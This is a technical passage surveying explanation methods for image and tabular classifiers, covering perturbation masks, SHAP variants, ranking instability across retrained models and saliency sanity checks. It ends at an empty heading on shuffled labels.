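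Dividing an image into more regions gives a finer map but can make it less consistent. Telnoff and colleagues repeated each explanation with new random copies and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.98 for a plain grid of 4 by 4 cells and 0.93 for text boxes, but fell to 0.62 when they added a grid of 30 by 10 cells around the text boxes. Each extra region adds a coefficient to estimate, so a finer map needs more runs to become equally consistent. The 4 by 4 grid gave the most consistent map, but with only 16 cells it could not have isolated a code.

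### Masks found by optimisation

Random masks spend most of their runs on uninformative combinations. If gradients are available, a computer can search for one informative mask instead. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 1 (keep) and 0 (remove) and minimise

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

where Φ(x; m) is the image x after removal and f_c is the probability of class c. The first term charges for every removed pixel, and the second is the probability that remains. The result is roughly the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. The mirror-image problem, minimising λ · Σm − f_c(Φ(x; m)), finds the smallest region that preserves it.

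The search follows the gradient, the slope of the probability with respect to the mask, for 300 steps. Unlike a plain gradient map, the finished mask describes a large change that anyone can check by editing the image. In a photograph of a truck, blurring a box suggested by the mask strongly reduced the truck's probability. Blurring the rear bumper, which another method had marked, raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

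A search for the mask that gives the lowest probability also finds flaws in the network. In one case the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi prevent this by shifting the image slightly at each step, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and enlarging the mask from a grid of 28 by 28. The coarse grid limits the mask's resolution, since each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels.

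### Necessary and sufficient regions

The two searches can disagree, for example on a photograph of two identical dogs on grass. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 1 if either dog is visible and 0 if neither is.

| Method | Left dog | Right dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering one region at a time (fall in probability) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, using all eight possible masks | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME, with equal weights for all eight copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
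| Smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction | Marked | Marked | Not marked |
| Smallest region that preserves the prediction | Marked | Not marked | Not marked |

Covering one region at a time gives a blank map because at least one dog always stays visible, which is enough to keep the score unchanged. RISE gives the grass a value of 0.75, although the network ignores it, because three of the four masks that show the grass also show a dog. Only differences between RISE values are meaningful, so a colour scale that starts at zero would wrongly make the grass look important.

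LIME's coefficients depend on σ. If each hidden region multiplies a copy's weight by 1/4, each dog's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2. As the weighting narrows further, the coefficients approach zero because the fit then depends almost entirely on copies with at most one region hidden.

Either dog is sufficient for the prediction, so removing the prediction requires removing both dogs, but preserving it requires keeping only one. The mask in the last row could just as well have marked the right dog, and a user who took that mask for a full account of the evidence would wrongly conclude that the network had ignored the unmarked dog.

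*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removal masks were generally sparser than preservation masks. In an image of a single dog, for example, covering the eyes and nose may be enough to prevent recognition, but showing only those parts may not be enough for the dog to be recognized.

### Which pixels are enough

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method for finding sufficient regions. It minimises ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + 2α, where g is the output to preserve, x is the original image, x̃ is the altered image and α limits how much of the image the mask may keep. Outside the mask, x̃ mixes a blurred copy of the image with a rotated, swirled and recoloured copy. The search also crops and recolours x̃ at random, so the mask doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

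In photographs of a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, SEAMS marked one or a few of the objects, as expected from the example of the two dogs, while DAVE, a gradient-based method for vision transformers, marked all of them.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested the masks on ImageNet by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest by interpolation. The correct class kept an average probability of 74.2% on the transformer ViT-B/16 and 76.3% on DeiT-III-B/16. DAVE, the next best method, reached 56.4% and 58.9%.

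Their control experiment makes these figures less impressive. On the smaller ViT-S/16, SEAMS kept 58.8%, but a random scatter of 10% of the pixels kept 51.6%. Interpolation can rebuild much of a photograph from evenly scattered pixels, so a high probability in this test doesn't establish that SEAMS found especially important ones. SEAMS did worse when the test removed the top-ranked pixels first, and several older methods lowered the probability faster. This is unsurprising, because SEAMS may mark only one of two dogs, leaving the other visible after the marked pixels are removed.

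Repeated searches on ViT-S/16 gave masks that overlapped by about 62%, measured as shared area divided by combined area. Masks from ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, overlapped by only 13%. The two networks apparently need different pixels for the same prediction, but even one network has more than one set of pixels that is enough for it.

### Learning to produce the map

An optimised mask needs a new search for every photograph. A second network can learn to produce masks instead, which moves most of the computation into training. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained such a network, called a masker, on the inner layers of a ResNet-50. Their best version was trained to mark a region that would preserve the correct class on its own and whose removal would leave the classifier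 as undecided as possible. Training on ten photographs per class instead of the full training set raised the error in locating objects by only 0.7 percentage points. That error measures plausibility, since it compares the masks with boxes that people drew around the objects.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to rank pixels by importance. The training goal comes from the deletion and insertion scores, which track the class's probability as pixels are removed or restored in the map's order. A ranking normally has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until two values swap places and then jumps. The paper uses a soft ranking instead, in which a region can be, for example, 70% first and 30% second. During training, the network ranks the cells of a grid with 7 to 28 cells per side, because ranking single pixels would encourage it to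 exploit the classifier's flaws.

They trained the explainer for ViT-B/16 and tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ranking | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| Learned ranking with three steps of extra training on the image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
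| TIS, which removes sets of image patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA, which optimises a ranking for each image | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |

The fast version predicts how the classifier would respond to removals without trying any of them on the image, so it loses the main attraction of perturbation. Its sharp outlines may also come partly from DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision network inside the explainer, rather than from the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that every new classifier needs a newly trained explainer, and that the scores they optimise are imperfect measures of a good explanation. The version with three extra steps is easier to trust because it does test the classifier on the image.

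The methods differ greatly in what one map costs:

| Method | Work for one map | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, 64 pixels wide, steps of 8 | 441 runs | No |
| LIME, default settings | 1,000 runs | No |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 runs | No |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 300 forward and backward passes | Yes |
| SEAMS, as tested on ViT-B/16 | 6,000 forward and backward passes | Yes |
| Learned ranking | One run of the explainer | Only in training |

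For SEAMS, 6,000 passes took 49 seconds per image. A version with 600 passes took 5 seconds and did slightly better in the test that keeps 10% of the pixels, so the full 6,000 passes are often unnecessary.

### What replaces the removed pixels

Every pixel in an image must have a value, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with others. This raises the baseline problem again, for part of the image. The usual replacements are a constant colour such as grey or black, random noise, a blurred copy of the region, or new content from a generative model. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a sliding square filled with random pixel values instead of grey.

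The main objection to these maps is that the altered images are unlike those the classifier was trained on. A classifier that was not trained on photographs with grey squares may respond to the square itself, so its score may fall because the image is strange and not because evidence is missing. The replacement can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a printed balloon.

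One reply is that a sliding square provides its own control. The same grey square covers the sky, the grass and the dog's face, so strangeness alone can't easily explain why the probability drops only at the face. This comparison needs no extra runs, but it doesn't rule out that the square looks stranger in some places than in others. Optimised masks lack this control because the search chooses their shape to change the score.

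Blurring avoids most sharp edges but leaves coarse colours and shapes in place. Petsiuk and colleagues found that good classifiers can often fill in a small blurred region from what remains, so a region that matters can appear not to. This remaining information also raised the scores for SEAMS, whose masks for the class probability kept less than 2% of the image on average across ten photographs. The mean probability was 0.93 when the kept pixels were surrounded by a blurred copy of the image, and 0.68 when they were surrounded by grey. For a spaniel, it was 0.93 with blur and 0.34 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the masks as sufficient only in combination with whatever replaces the removed pixels.

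Generated content looks more natural, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes a version of LIME that fills hidden superpixels with it. But this requires a second model, whose mistakes affect the map. If a dog's head is hidden, the generator may paint a new one, and the original head will then seem unimportant. Phang and colleagues found little benefit from more elaborate replacements when locating objects. With a fixed classifier, their error was 36.1% without filling, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two generative models, although one of the generators improved another measure.

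Training the classifier on masked images addresses the objection that such images are unfamiliar to it. It also lowered Phang and colleagues' error to 33.2%. But they warn that the maps then show regions that could be useful to any classifier, and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. For a classifier already in use, a more modest check is to make two maps, one with grey and one with blur. This doubles the number of runs, but where the maps disagree, as they might for the spaniel, the user knows that the result depends on the replacement.

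## Tabular features: one number per column

A computer stores both a photograph and a table row as a list of numbers, and most of the methods described so far can run on either. In a table, each column has the same meaning in every row. The fourth column in a table of patients, for example, might contain systolic blood pressure, always in the same unit. The fourth pixel of a photograph, by contrast, may show sky in one image and fur in the next. A pixel on its own is only a colour, and it becomes part of an eye or an edge only together with the pixels around it.

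### Pixels and columns compared

| | Photograph | Table row |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 50,176 pixels at 224 by 224 | Often ten to a few hundred columns |
| Order | Rearranging the pixels destroys the image | The order of the columns carries no information |
| Correlation | Strongest between neighbours | Possible between any two columns |
| Smoothing | Averaging neighbouring values can reduce noise | A column has no neighbours, and an average of age and income means nothing |
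| Categories | None, since every value is a brightness | Common, such as region or occupation |
| Display | Heat map | List or bar chart with signs |
| Combining many inputs | Little use unless the images are aligned | Useful, because a column means the same in every row |
| Checking the result | Compare the map with the visible objects | Compare with knowledge of the field, or change a value and run the model again |

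Having few columns helps because a person can read every value and a computer can try many sets of columns, sometimes all of them. But correlation causes more trouble than in images. Pixels that carry the same information usually lie side by side, so superpixels or smoothing group them. Two columns that carry much the same information, such as weight and body mass index, can be at opposite ends of a bar chart with nothing to link them.

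A bar chart of feature scores is harder to check by eye than a heat map. Anyone can see that a heat map misses the dog, but a bar chart shows no such visible mismatch. A doctor may find it odd that high blood pressure lowers a predicted risk, but the model may really work that way. Tabular scores are easier to check by experiment, because editing one cell and running the model again takes seconds, and the edited row is realistic as long as the column doesn't depend closely on others.

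A column means the same thing in every row, so an analyst can combine its contributions across rows. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, rank a model's columns by their average absolute contribution. This average hides how the effect varies. A column that contributes 1 in every row has the same average as one that contributes 100 in one row out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. A summary plot shows the variation by drawing one dot per row for each column. The dot's position gives the column's contribution and its colour gives the column's value, so a rare but large effect appears as a few dots far from the others.

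### Why slopes suit tables badly

Many models for tables consist of hundreds of decision trees whose outputs add up to the score. XGBoost, a popular program, trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. At every branch, a tree compares one column with a threshold. Suppose a tree adds 0.5 to the score if blood pressure is above 140 and nothing otherwise. The slope is zero at 139 and at 150, and undefined at 140, where the score jumps. Adding more trees adds more steps, but the score stays flat between them. A gradient map would therefore give every column a zero, even though blood pressure affects the prediction.

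Neural networks for tables do have a slope for each feature, but changing a feature's units can reverse the ranking of the slopes. If a network's score rises by 0.02 per year of age and by 0.00001 per dollar of income, age has the larger slope. Recording income in units of $10,000 and adjusting the network to match raises income's slope to 0.1, five times that of age, without changing any prediction.

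Contributions don't depend on the units of a column. For a linear model with independent columns, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the contribution of column j as w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), where w_j is the column's weight and E[x_j] is its average. A person who is five years older and $20,000 richer than average gets a contribution of 0.1 for age and 0.2 for income, whichever unit income is measured in. A slope is also meaningless for a column of categories such as occupation, because no value is slightly above "plumber".

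### KernelSHAP and LIME

Calculating Shapley values requires a score for every set of columns, with the other columns missing. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates these scores for any model and then uses regression to recover the Shapley values.

To find the score v(S) when only the columns in the set S are known, KernelSHAP takes K background rows, usually from the training data. It overwrites their S columns with the values from the row it is explaining, runs the model on all K rows and averages the results. It then looks for the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_M that minimise

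Σ_S k(S) · (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{j in S} φ_j)², with k(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)].

Here M is the number of columns, s is the number of columns in S, and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten columns, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has about 0.0014. Sets with almost no columns or almost all columns known count most because they show most directly what a single column does. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the contributions to add up to the difference between the row's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee prove that if the sum includes every set, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

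With ten columns and 100 background rows, this takes about 100,000 runs of the model for one row of the table. With 30 columns there are more than a billion sets, so KernelSHAP draws a random sample of them, favouring those with large weights. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that the matrix part of the regression is the same for every row, so it can be computed once and reused. The model runs still have to be repeated for each row.

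LIME also fits a linear formula to altered copies of the row, but its standard software draws a new value for each column separately, following that column's distribution in the training data. By default it divides numerical columns into quartiles. The regression's input for each column is 1 if the new value falls in the same quartile or category as the original and 0 if it doesn't. Copies that resemble the row more closely get more weight. KernelSHAP fills in all the missing columns from the same background row, so it at least preserves the correlations among them.

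Shapley values and LIME also make different comparisons. Aas and colleagues use the example of a driver's probability of crashing. Shapley values divide up the difference between that probability and the average for everyone with a licence, while LIME compares it with the average for people similar to the driver. A young man may get a large Shapley value for age but a small LIME value, because LIME compares him with other young men, and both values can be right. But LIME doesn't guarantee that its values add up to the difference they are meant to explain.

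### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues give an example of why trees need a careful method. A tree predicts a disease score of 80 for people with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, so the average prediction is 20, and the prediction for a person with both symptoms is 60 points above it. Each symptom's Shapley value for that person is 30.

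An older method, by Saabas, follows the person's path down the tree and credits each column with the change in the average at its branch. The tree splits on fever first, which raises the average from 20 to 40, and then on cough, which raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.

Suppose another tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. The average output is 25, a cough raises it to 50, and fever raises it to 90. Cough's credit under the Saabas method falls from 40 to 25, although this tree relies on cough more than the previous one did. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues found the same fault in two common measures of a column's importance to a whole model, the number of splits on the column and the reduction in error from those splits.

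TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for trees without trying every set of columns separately. A row can reach a given leaf only if it passes a short list of threshold tests, and many sets of known columns lead to the same tests. TreeSHAP sends all the sets down the tree together and tracks the share that reaches each branch. It tracks this share separately for each set size because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. It then sums the results over all the trees, which the linearity axiom allows.

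The running time is proportional to T·L·D² instead of T·L·2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves, D the greatest depth and M the number of columns. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 columns, T·L·D² is about 10⁸, while T·L·2^M is about 10³⁶. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of an XGBoost model of this size in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the running time further, to T·L·D.

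TreeSHAP is often called "exact". As *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows, this means that the algorithm divides the credit exactly, given a rule for missing columns. In the original version, when a tree tests a missing column, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. If 300 rows went left and 100 went right, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The other version fills missing columns from background rows, as KernelSHAP does. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), this version is the software's default, and the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. The two versions can give different numbers for the same trees and the same row, so a report of "exact SHAP values" should name the version.

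### Two ways to remove a column

Suppose a table has two columns, a and b, which are always equal. Both are 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. The model returns a and ignores b, and we want to explain its output for the row (1, 1). This example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019).

One way to remove a column is to sample its values independently of the remaining columns. The other is to condition on the remaining columns, averaging only over values that could occur with them.

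| Known columns | Average score, sampling independently | Average score, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 |
| Only b | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of a** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Contribution of b** | **0** | **0.25** |

The only difference is in the row where just b is known. With independent sampling, a is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average score stays at 0.5. With conditioning, b = 1 implies a = 1, so the score is 1. Whichever column is added first then gets the whole 0.5, so each column averages 0.25 over the two orders, even though the model never reads b.

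Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so they approximated them in KernelSHAP with independent sampling. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the approximation is a flaw or an improvement, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

### The case for sampling independently

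Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model should treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find the effect of an input, one sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Setting b to 1 in the model's input doesn't change a, even if the two always agree in the outside world. The correct average is therefore the one without conditioning, and computing it doesn't require knowing why the columns are correlated.

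This argument is only about how the program responds to its inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "interventional" for the effect of changing a model's input and "causal" for values that also include real-world effects between columns. For example, if a patient's weight rises, blood pressure may rise too, but editing the weight cell leaves the blood pressure cell unchanged.

The result for b under conditioning appears to violate the dummy axiom, the rule that an unused feature gets zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom holds for the table of average scores, where knowing b changes the average. It fails for the model, which is what a user cares about.

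The main objection is that independent sampling creates rows that can't exist, such as the row a = 0, b = 1 that the model has to score in the example. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a table whose third column is the product of the other two. Replacing that column's value independently almost always makes the row impossible, and nothing in training determined how the model should respond to such a row.

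This can change the explanation a great deal. The model f = 3a − 2b gives the same predictions as f = a in every row where a and b are equal. With independent sampling, the contributions of a and b at (1, 1) are 1.5 and −1 for the first model, and 0.5 and 0 for the second. With conditioning, they are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. The numbers 1.5 and −1 correctly describe the formula, but a user might conclude that a high b counts against this person, which never happens in the data. Kumar and colleagues also warn that people can manipulate tabular explanations.

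### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues regard a contribution as what someone learns about the prediction from knowing a column's value. On that view, b deserves credit because knowing b is as good as knowing a. They consider KernelSHAP's results potentially "completely wrong" when columns are strongly correlated, and propose four ways to estimate the conditional averages:

- Assume that the columns follow a joint normal distribution, which gives a formula for the missing columns.
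- Keep each column's actual distribution and assume a normal form only for the dependence between columns.
- Find training rows whose known columns resemble those of the row, and average the model's output using the missing columns from those rows.
- Combine the search for similar rows, when few columns are known, with one of the normal assumptions when many are known.

The combination is needed because similar rows become scarce as the number of known columns grows. In the experiments, searching for similar rows worked very well when few columns were known, and assuming normal distributions worked better when more were known.

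In a simulation with three normally distributed columns and a linear model, assuming a normal distribution and searching for similar rows both gave estimates closer to the correct values than KernelSHAP did once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But Aas and colleagues defined the correct values by conditioning, and Janzing and colleagues would define them differently. The simulation shows that the two methods estimate the conditional values well, but it doesn't test whether conditioning is the right definition.

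Conditioning is also difficult in practice because d columns give 2^d sets to condition on. The explanation therefore needs a second model of how the columns depend on each other, and errors in that model affect the contributions. The original TreeSHAP avoids a second model by using the counts of training rows in the trees. Kumar and colleagues point out that it therefore assigns zero contribution to columns that appear in none of the trees, and Aas and colleagues found that it can be very inaccurate when columns are correlated.

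More basically, the result depends on which columns the analyst includes. If the analyst adds another copy of a, each of the three columns gets about 0.17, and with ten equal columns each gets 0.05. Column a then looks a tenth as important as it would without copies, although the model's use of it hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive column with a harmless-looking duplicate. Two people auditing the same model for fairness could report different numbers for the sensitive column, depending on whether they include the duplicate.

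Knowledge of causes can reduce the ambiguity. Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If a causes b, a gets 0.5 and b gets 0, but if b causes a, b gets all the credit even though the model reads only a. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation.

### Choosing a rule

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice of sampling method depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know which columns the bank's model uses, which favours independent sampling. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about one particular model, which may use only one gene from a correlated group.

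To test the biological case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one column from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Ranking the genes by conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent sampling. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, another linear model that spreads its weight over correlated columns, also improved the rankings from independent sampling. An analyst can therefore change the model instead of the rule for missing columns.

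Conditioning can also show that a model uses a column indirectly. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditioning gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. The same approach could show that a model depends on a protected attribute through other columns, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also show this.

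Independent sampling is the better default for explaining what a given model does, because it correctly gives b zero when the model is f = a, while the other rule's 0.25 is easy to misread. It still needs a check for impossible rows. It also helps to add up the contributions of strongly correlated columns, as Aas and colleagues suggest for presenting results. In the worked example, a and b together contribute 0.5 under both rules, for both f = a and f = 3a − 2b. The rules differ only in how they divide that total between a and b.

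### Equally good models with opposite rankings

A contribution describes one trained model, and retraining can produce an equally accurate model that uses different columns. In the example, f = a and f = b make the same prediction for every real row. With independent sampling at (1, 1), a contributes 0.5 and b contributes 0 when f = a, and the reverse is true when f = b.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this observation into a theorem about ranking columns by their importance in a whole model, measured, for example, by average absolute contribution over many rows. If equally good models rank two correlated columns in opposite orders, no fixed ranking that orders every pair of columns can match all the models.

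To prove this, suppose such a ranking exists. It orders every pair, so it places either a above b or b above a, and because it is fixed, it uses the same order for every model. If it places a above b, it doesn't match the model in which b is more important. If it places b above a, it doesn't match the other model.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues support with a symmetry argument. If two columns play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a trained model gives another model with the same expected error but with the two importances swapped. Few real columns are exactly interchangeable, so how often rankings reverse in practice has to be measured.

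Caraker and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Their Lean files contain 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The theorem on rankings uses none of these axioms, only the assumption of opposite orders. Writing the theory in Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

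Some of their further results do depend on the axioms, which describe how boosted trees divide their splits between correlated columns. Lean confirms that those results follow from the axioms, but it doesn't check whether real trees behave as the axioms describe. For a correlation of 0.9, the axioms imply that the trees split on the favoured column 5.26 times as often as on its partner, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

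Their account of earlier work should also be read with caution. They write that completeness, the property that contributions add up to the score difference, can't coexist with linearity, but Janzing and colleagues list both among the properties of integrated gradients and Shapley values. Their statement that SHAP can misrank columns with true-or-false values has better support. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a column relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal rule that explains the prediction, and proves that an irrelevant column can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

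### How often rankings reverse

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

| Columns in the dataset | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
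| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |

A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair of its columns is unstable. A table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs, so the share rises with width partly because wider tables have more pairs. The unstable pair may also consist of two unimportant columns, so the 68% is not the chance that a dataset's most important column changes. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but they give the chance of detecting one as 60% in some places and 32% in others. Chance can also push a fairly stable pair over the 10% line, which would make the 68% too high.

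Individual datasets show that a reversal requires both a high correlation and similar importance. In a dataset of breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their order differed in 2% of comparisons. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

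For neural networks trained on the tumour data, 87% of the 435 pairs of columns were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. KernelSHAP's random sampling could have caused some of this instability, so Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different background rows. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200, so most of the instability came from retraining.

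In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated income columns, at least one of 25 models would have given a different main reason for 43.2% of the rejected applicants. A lender that uses one fixed model will give the same applicant the same reason every time, but the reason may change when the model is retrained.

Caraker and colleagues argue that conditioning doesn't solve the problem when two columns have equal effects. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it used the SHAP software's interventional mode, which fills missing columns from background rows without conditioning on the known ones. They acknowledge that the experiment isn't an exact test. With exact copies, conditioning avoids the conflict by producing a tie. It gives a and b the same contribution in every model because it never evaluates rows in which they differ.

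### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy that also allows ties. They train M models with different random seeds, compute every column's importance in each model and average the results. If half the models use column a and half use column b, the two columns get equal averages, and the report presents them as tied.

Averages from a finite number of models are rarely exactly equal, so a rule is needed for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference in importance between two columns by its standard error and treat the pair as unstable if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. They estimate that reducing reversals between averages to 5% takes at least 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. This works out to three models if Δ equals σ and 271 if Δ is a tenth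 of σ.

They recommend averaging 25 models for general use, which reduced the reversal rate for one pair of features in a dataset of German loans from 40% to zero. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, averages of 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. The reported rate was zero for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so if each average used 50 different models, all the averages were the same and couldn't disagree. Their formula gives about 120 models for this pair.

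The averages show which columns matter to models trained in this way, so they suit a scientific paper or a general report. They don't show why the model in use rejected a particular applicant, since that model may rely on a and ignore b. To explain the rejection, the lender needs the contributions from its own model and a warning that the model could have relied on b instead.

### Rows given to a language model as text

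Some recent systems turn a table row into text and ask a language model for the prediction. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) adapt Shapley-style explanations to such systems. They turned each row into a string such as "age:50 workclass:private" and fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from 14 columns of census data, and to predict heart disease from 13 columns.

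A language model splits this string into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Removing one token could turn an age of 50 into 0 or leave a field name without a value. TabSHAP therefore removes the whole field, both name and value, and puts nothing in its place. This avoids choosing a replacement value, but a row with half its fields missing is unlike the complete rows used in fine-tuning, so the off-distribution problem remains.

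For each set of fields, TabSHAP compares the model's class probabilities with those for the complete row. It measures the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and converts the result into a similarity between 0 and 1. A field's score is the average similarity over the sets that include it minus the average over the sets that don't. TabSHAP always tries the sets with exactly one field missing and adds random ones, up to a total of 800. Both datasets reach that limit, so explaining one row takes about 800 runs of the language model.

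TabSHAP's results are not Shapley values, because it gives equal weight to all the sets it tries. Chaudhary and colleagues call it a tractable proxy. The values also don't show direction: a field that pushes the prediction towards a high income and one that pushes it towards a low income can both get a large positive value, because removing either one changes the probabilities. TabSHAP then subtracts the smallest value from every value and rescales the results to add up to one. The least important field therefore always gets zero, and weak and strong effects can look alike, as in heat maps scaled to their own maximum.

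On the census data, TabSHAP's overall ranking of the columns had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with a TreeSHAP ranking from an XGBoost model, where 1 means the same order. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the language model uses different logic from XGBoost and favours columns with descriptive text. The comparison can't establish this, because it changes both the model and the explanation method. Running KernelSHAP or TabSHAP on both models would separate the two effects.

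Chaudhary and colleagues also removed fields in order of importance and found that the language model's confidence fell faster with TabSHAP's order than with a random order or XGBoost's. The XGBoost order is easy to beat because it describes a different model. A stronger baseline would rank the fields by how much the probability changes when each one is removed on its own, which takes 14 runs for a census row instead of 800.

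## Does the map depend on the trained model?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways and found that some popular methods gave almost the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

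Weight randomization starts with a trained network's map for one image and one class. The researcher replaces some of the weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image and class, and measures how similar the two maps are.

The cascading version randomizes the weights starting at the layer that computes the logits and working down towards the input. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, until no learned weights remained. They also randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see how much a map depends on each layer. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

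They used four measures of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by size alone |
| Structural similarity index (SSIM) | The means, variances and covariance of small patches |
| Correlation of histograms of gradients (HOG) | The directions of edges in each part of the map |

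Each measure is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a check, the researchers compared maps of 50 photographs to random noise, and every average was between −0.005 and 0.005.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random values replaced the learned weights, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. In a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with entirely random weights.

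Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Measures of visual similarity between the original and randomized maps also stayed high. But the rank correlation that took the signs of the values into account fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so randomization had scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class.

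Grad-CAM's good result depends on the measure used. On Inception v3, its SSIM was about as high as for the two guided methods, which failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have no negative values, so two unrelated Grad-CAM maps may look more alike than two unrelated grainy maps would. The comparison with random noise doesn't account for this.

### Training on shuffled labels

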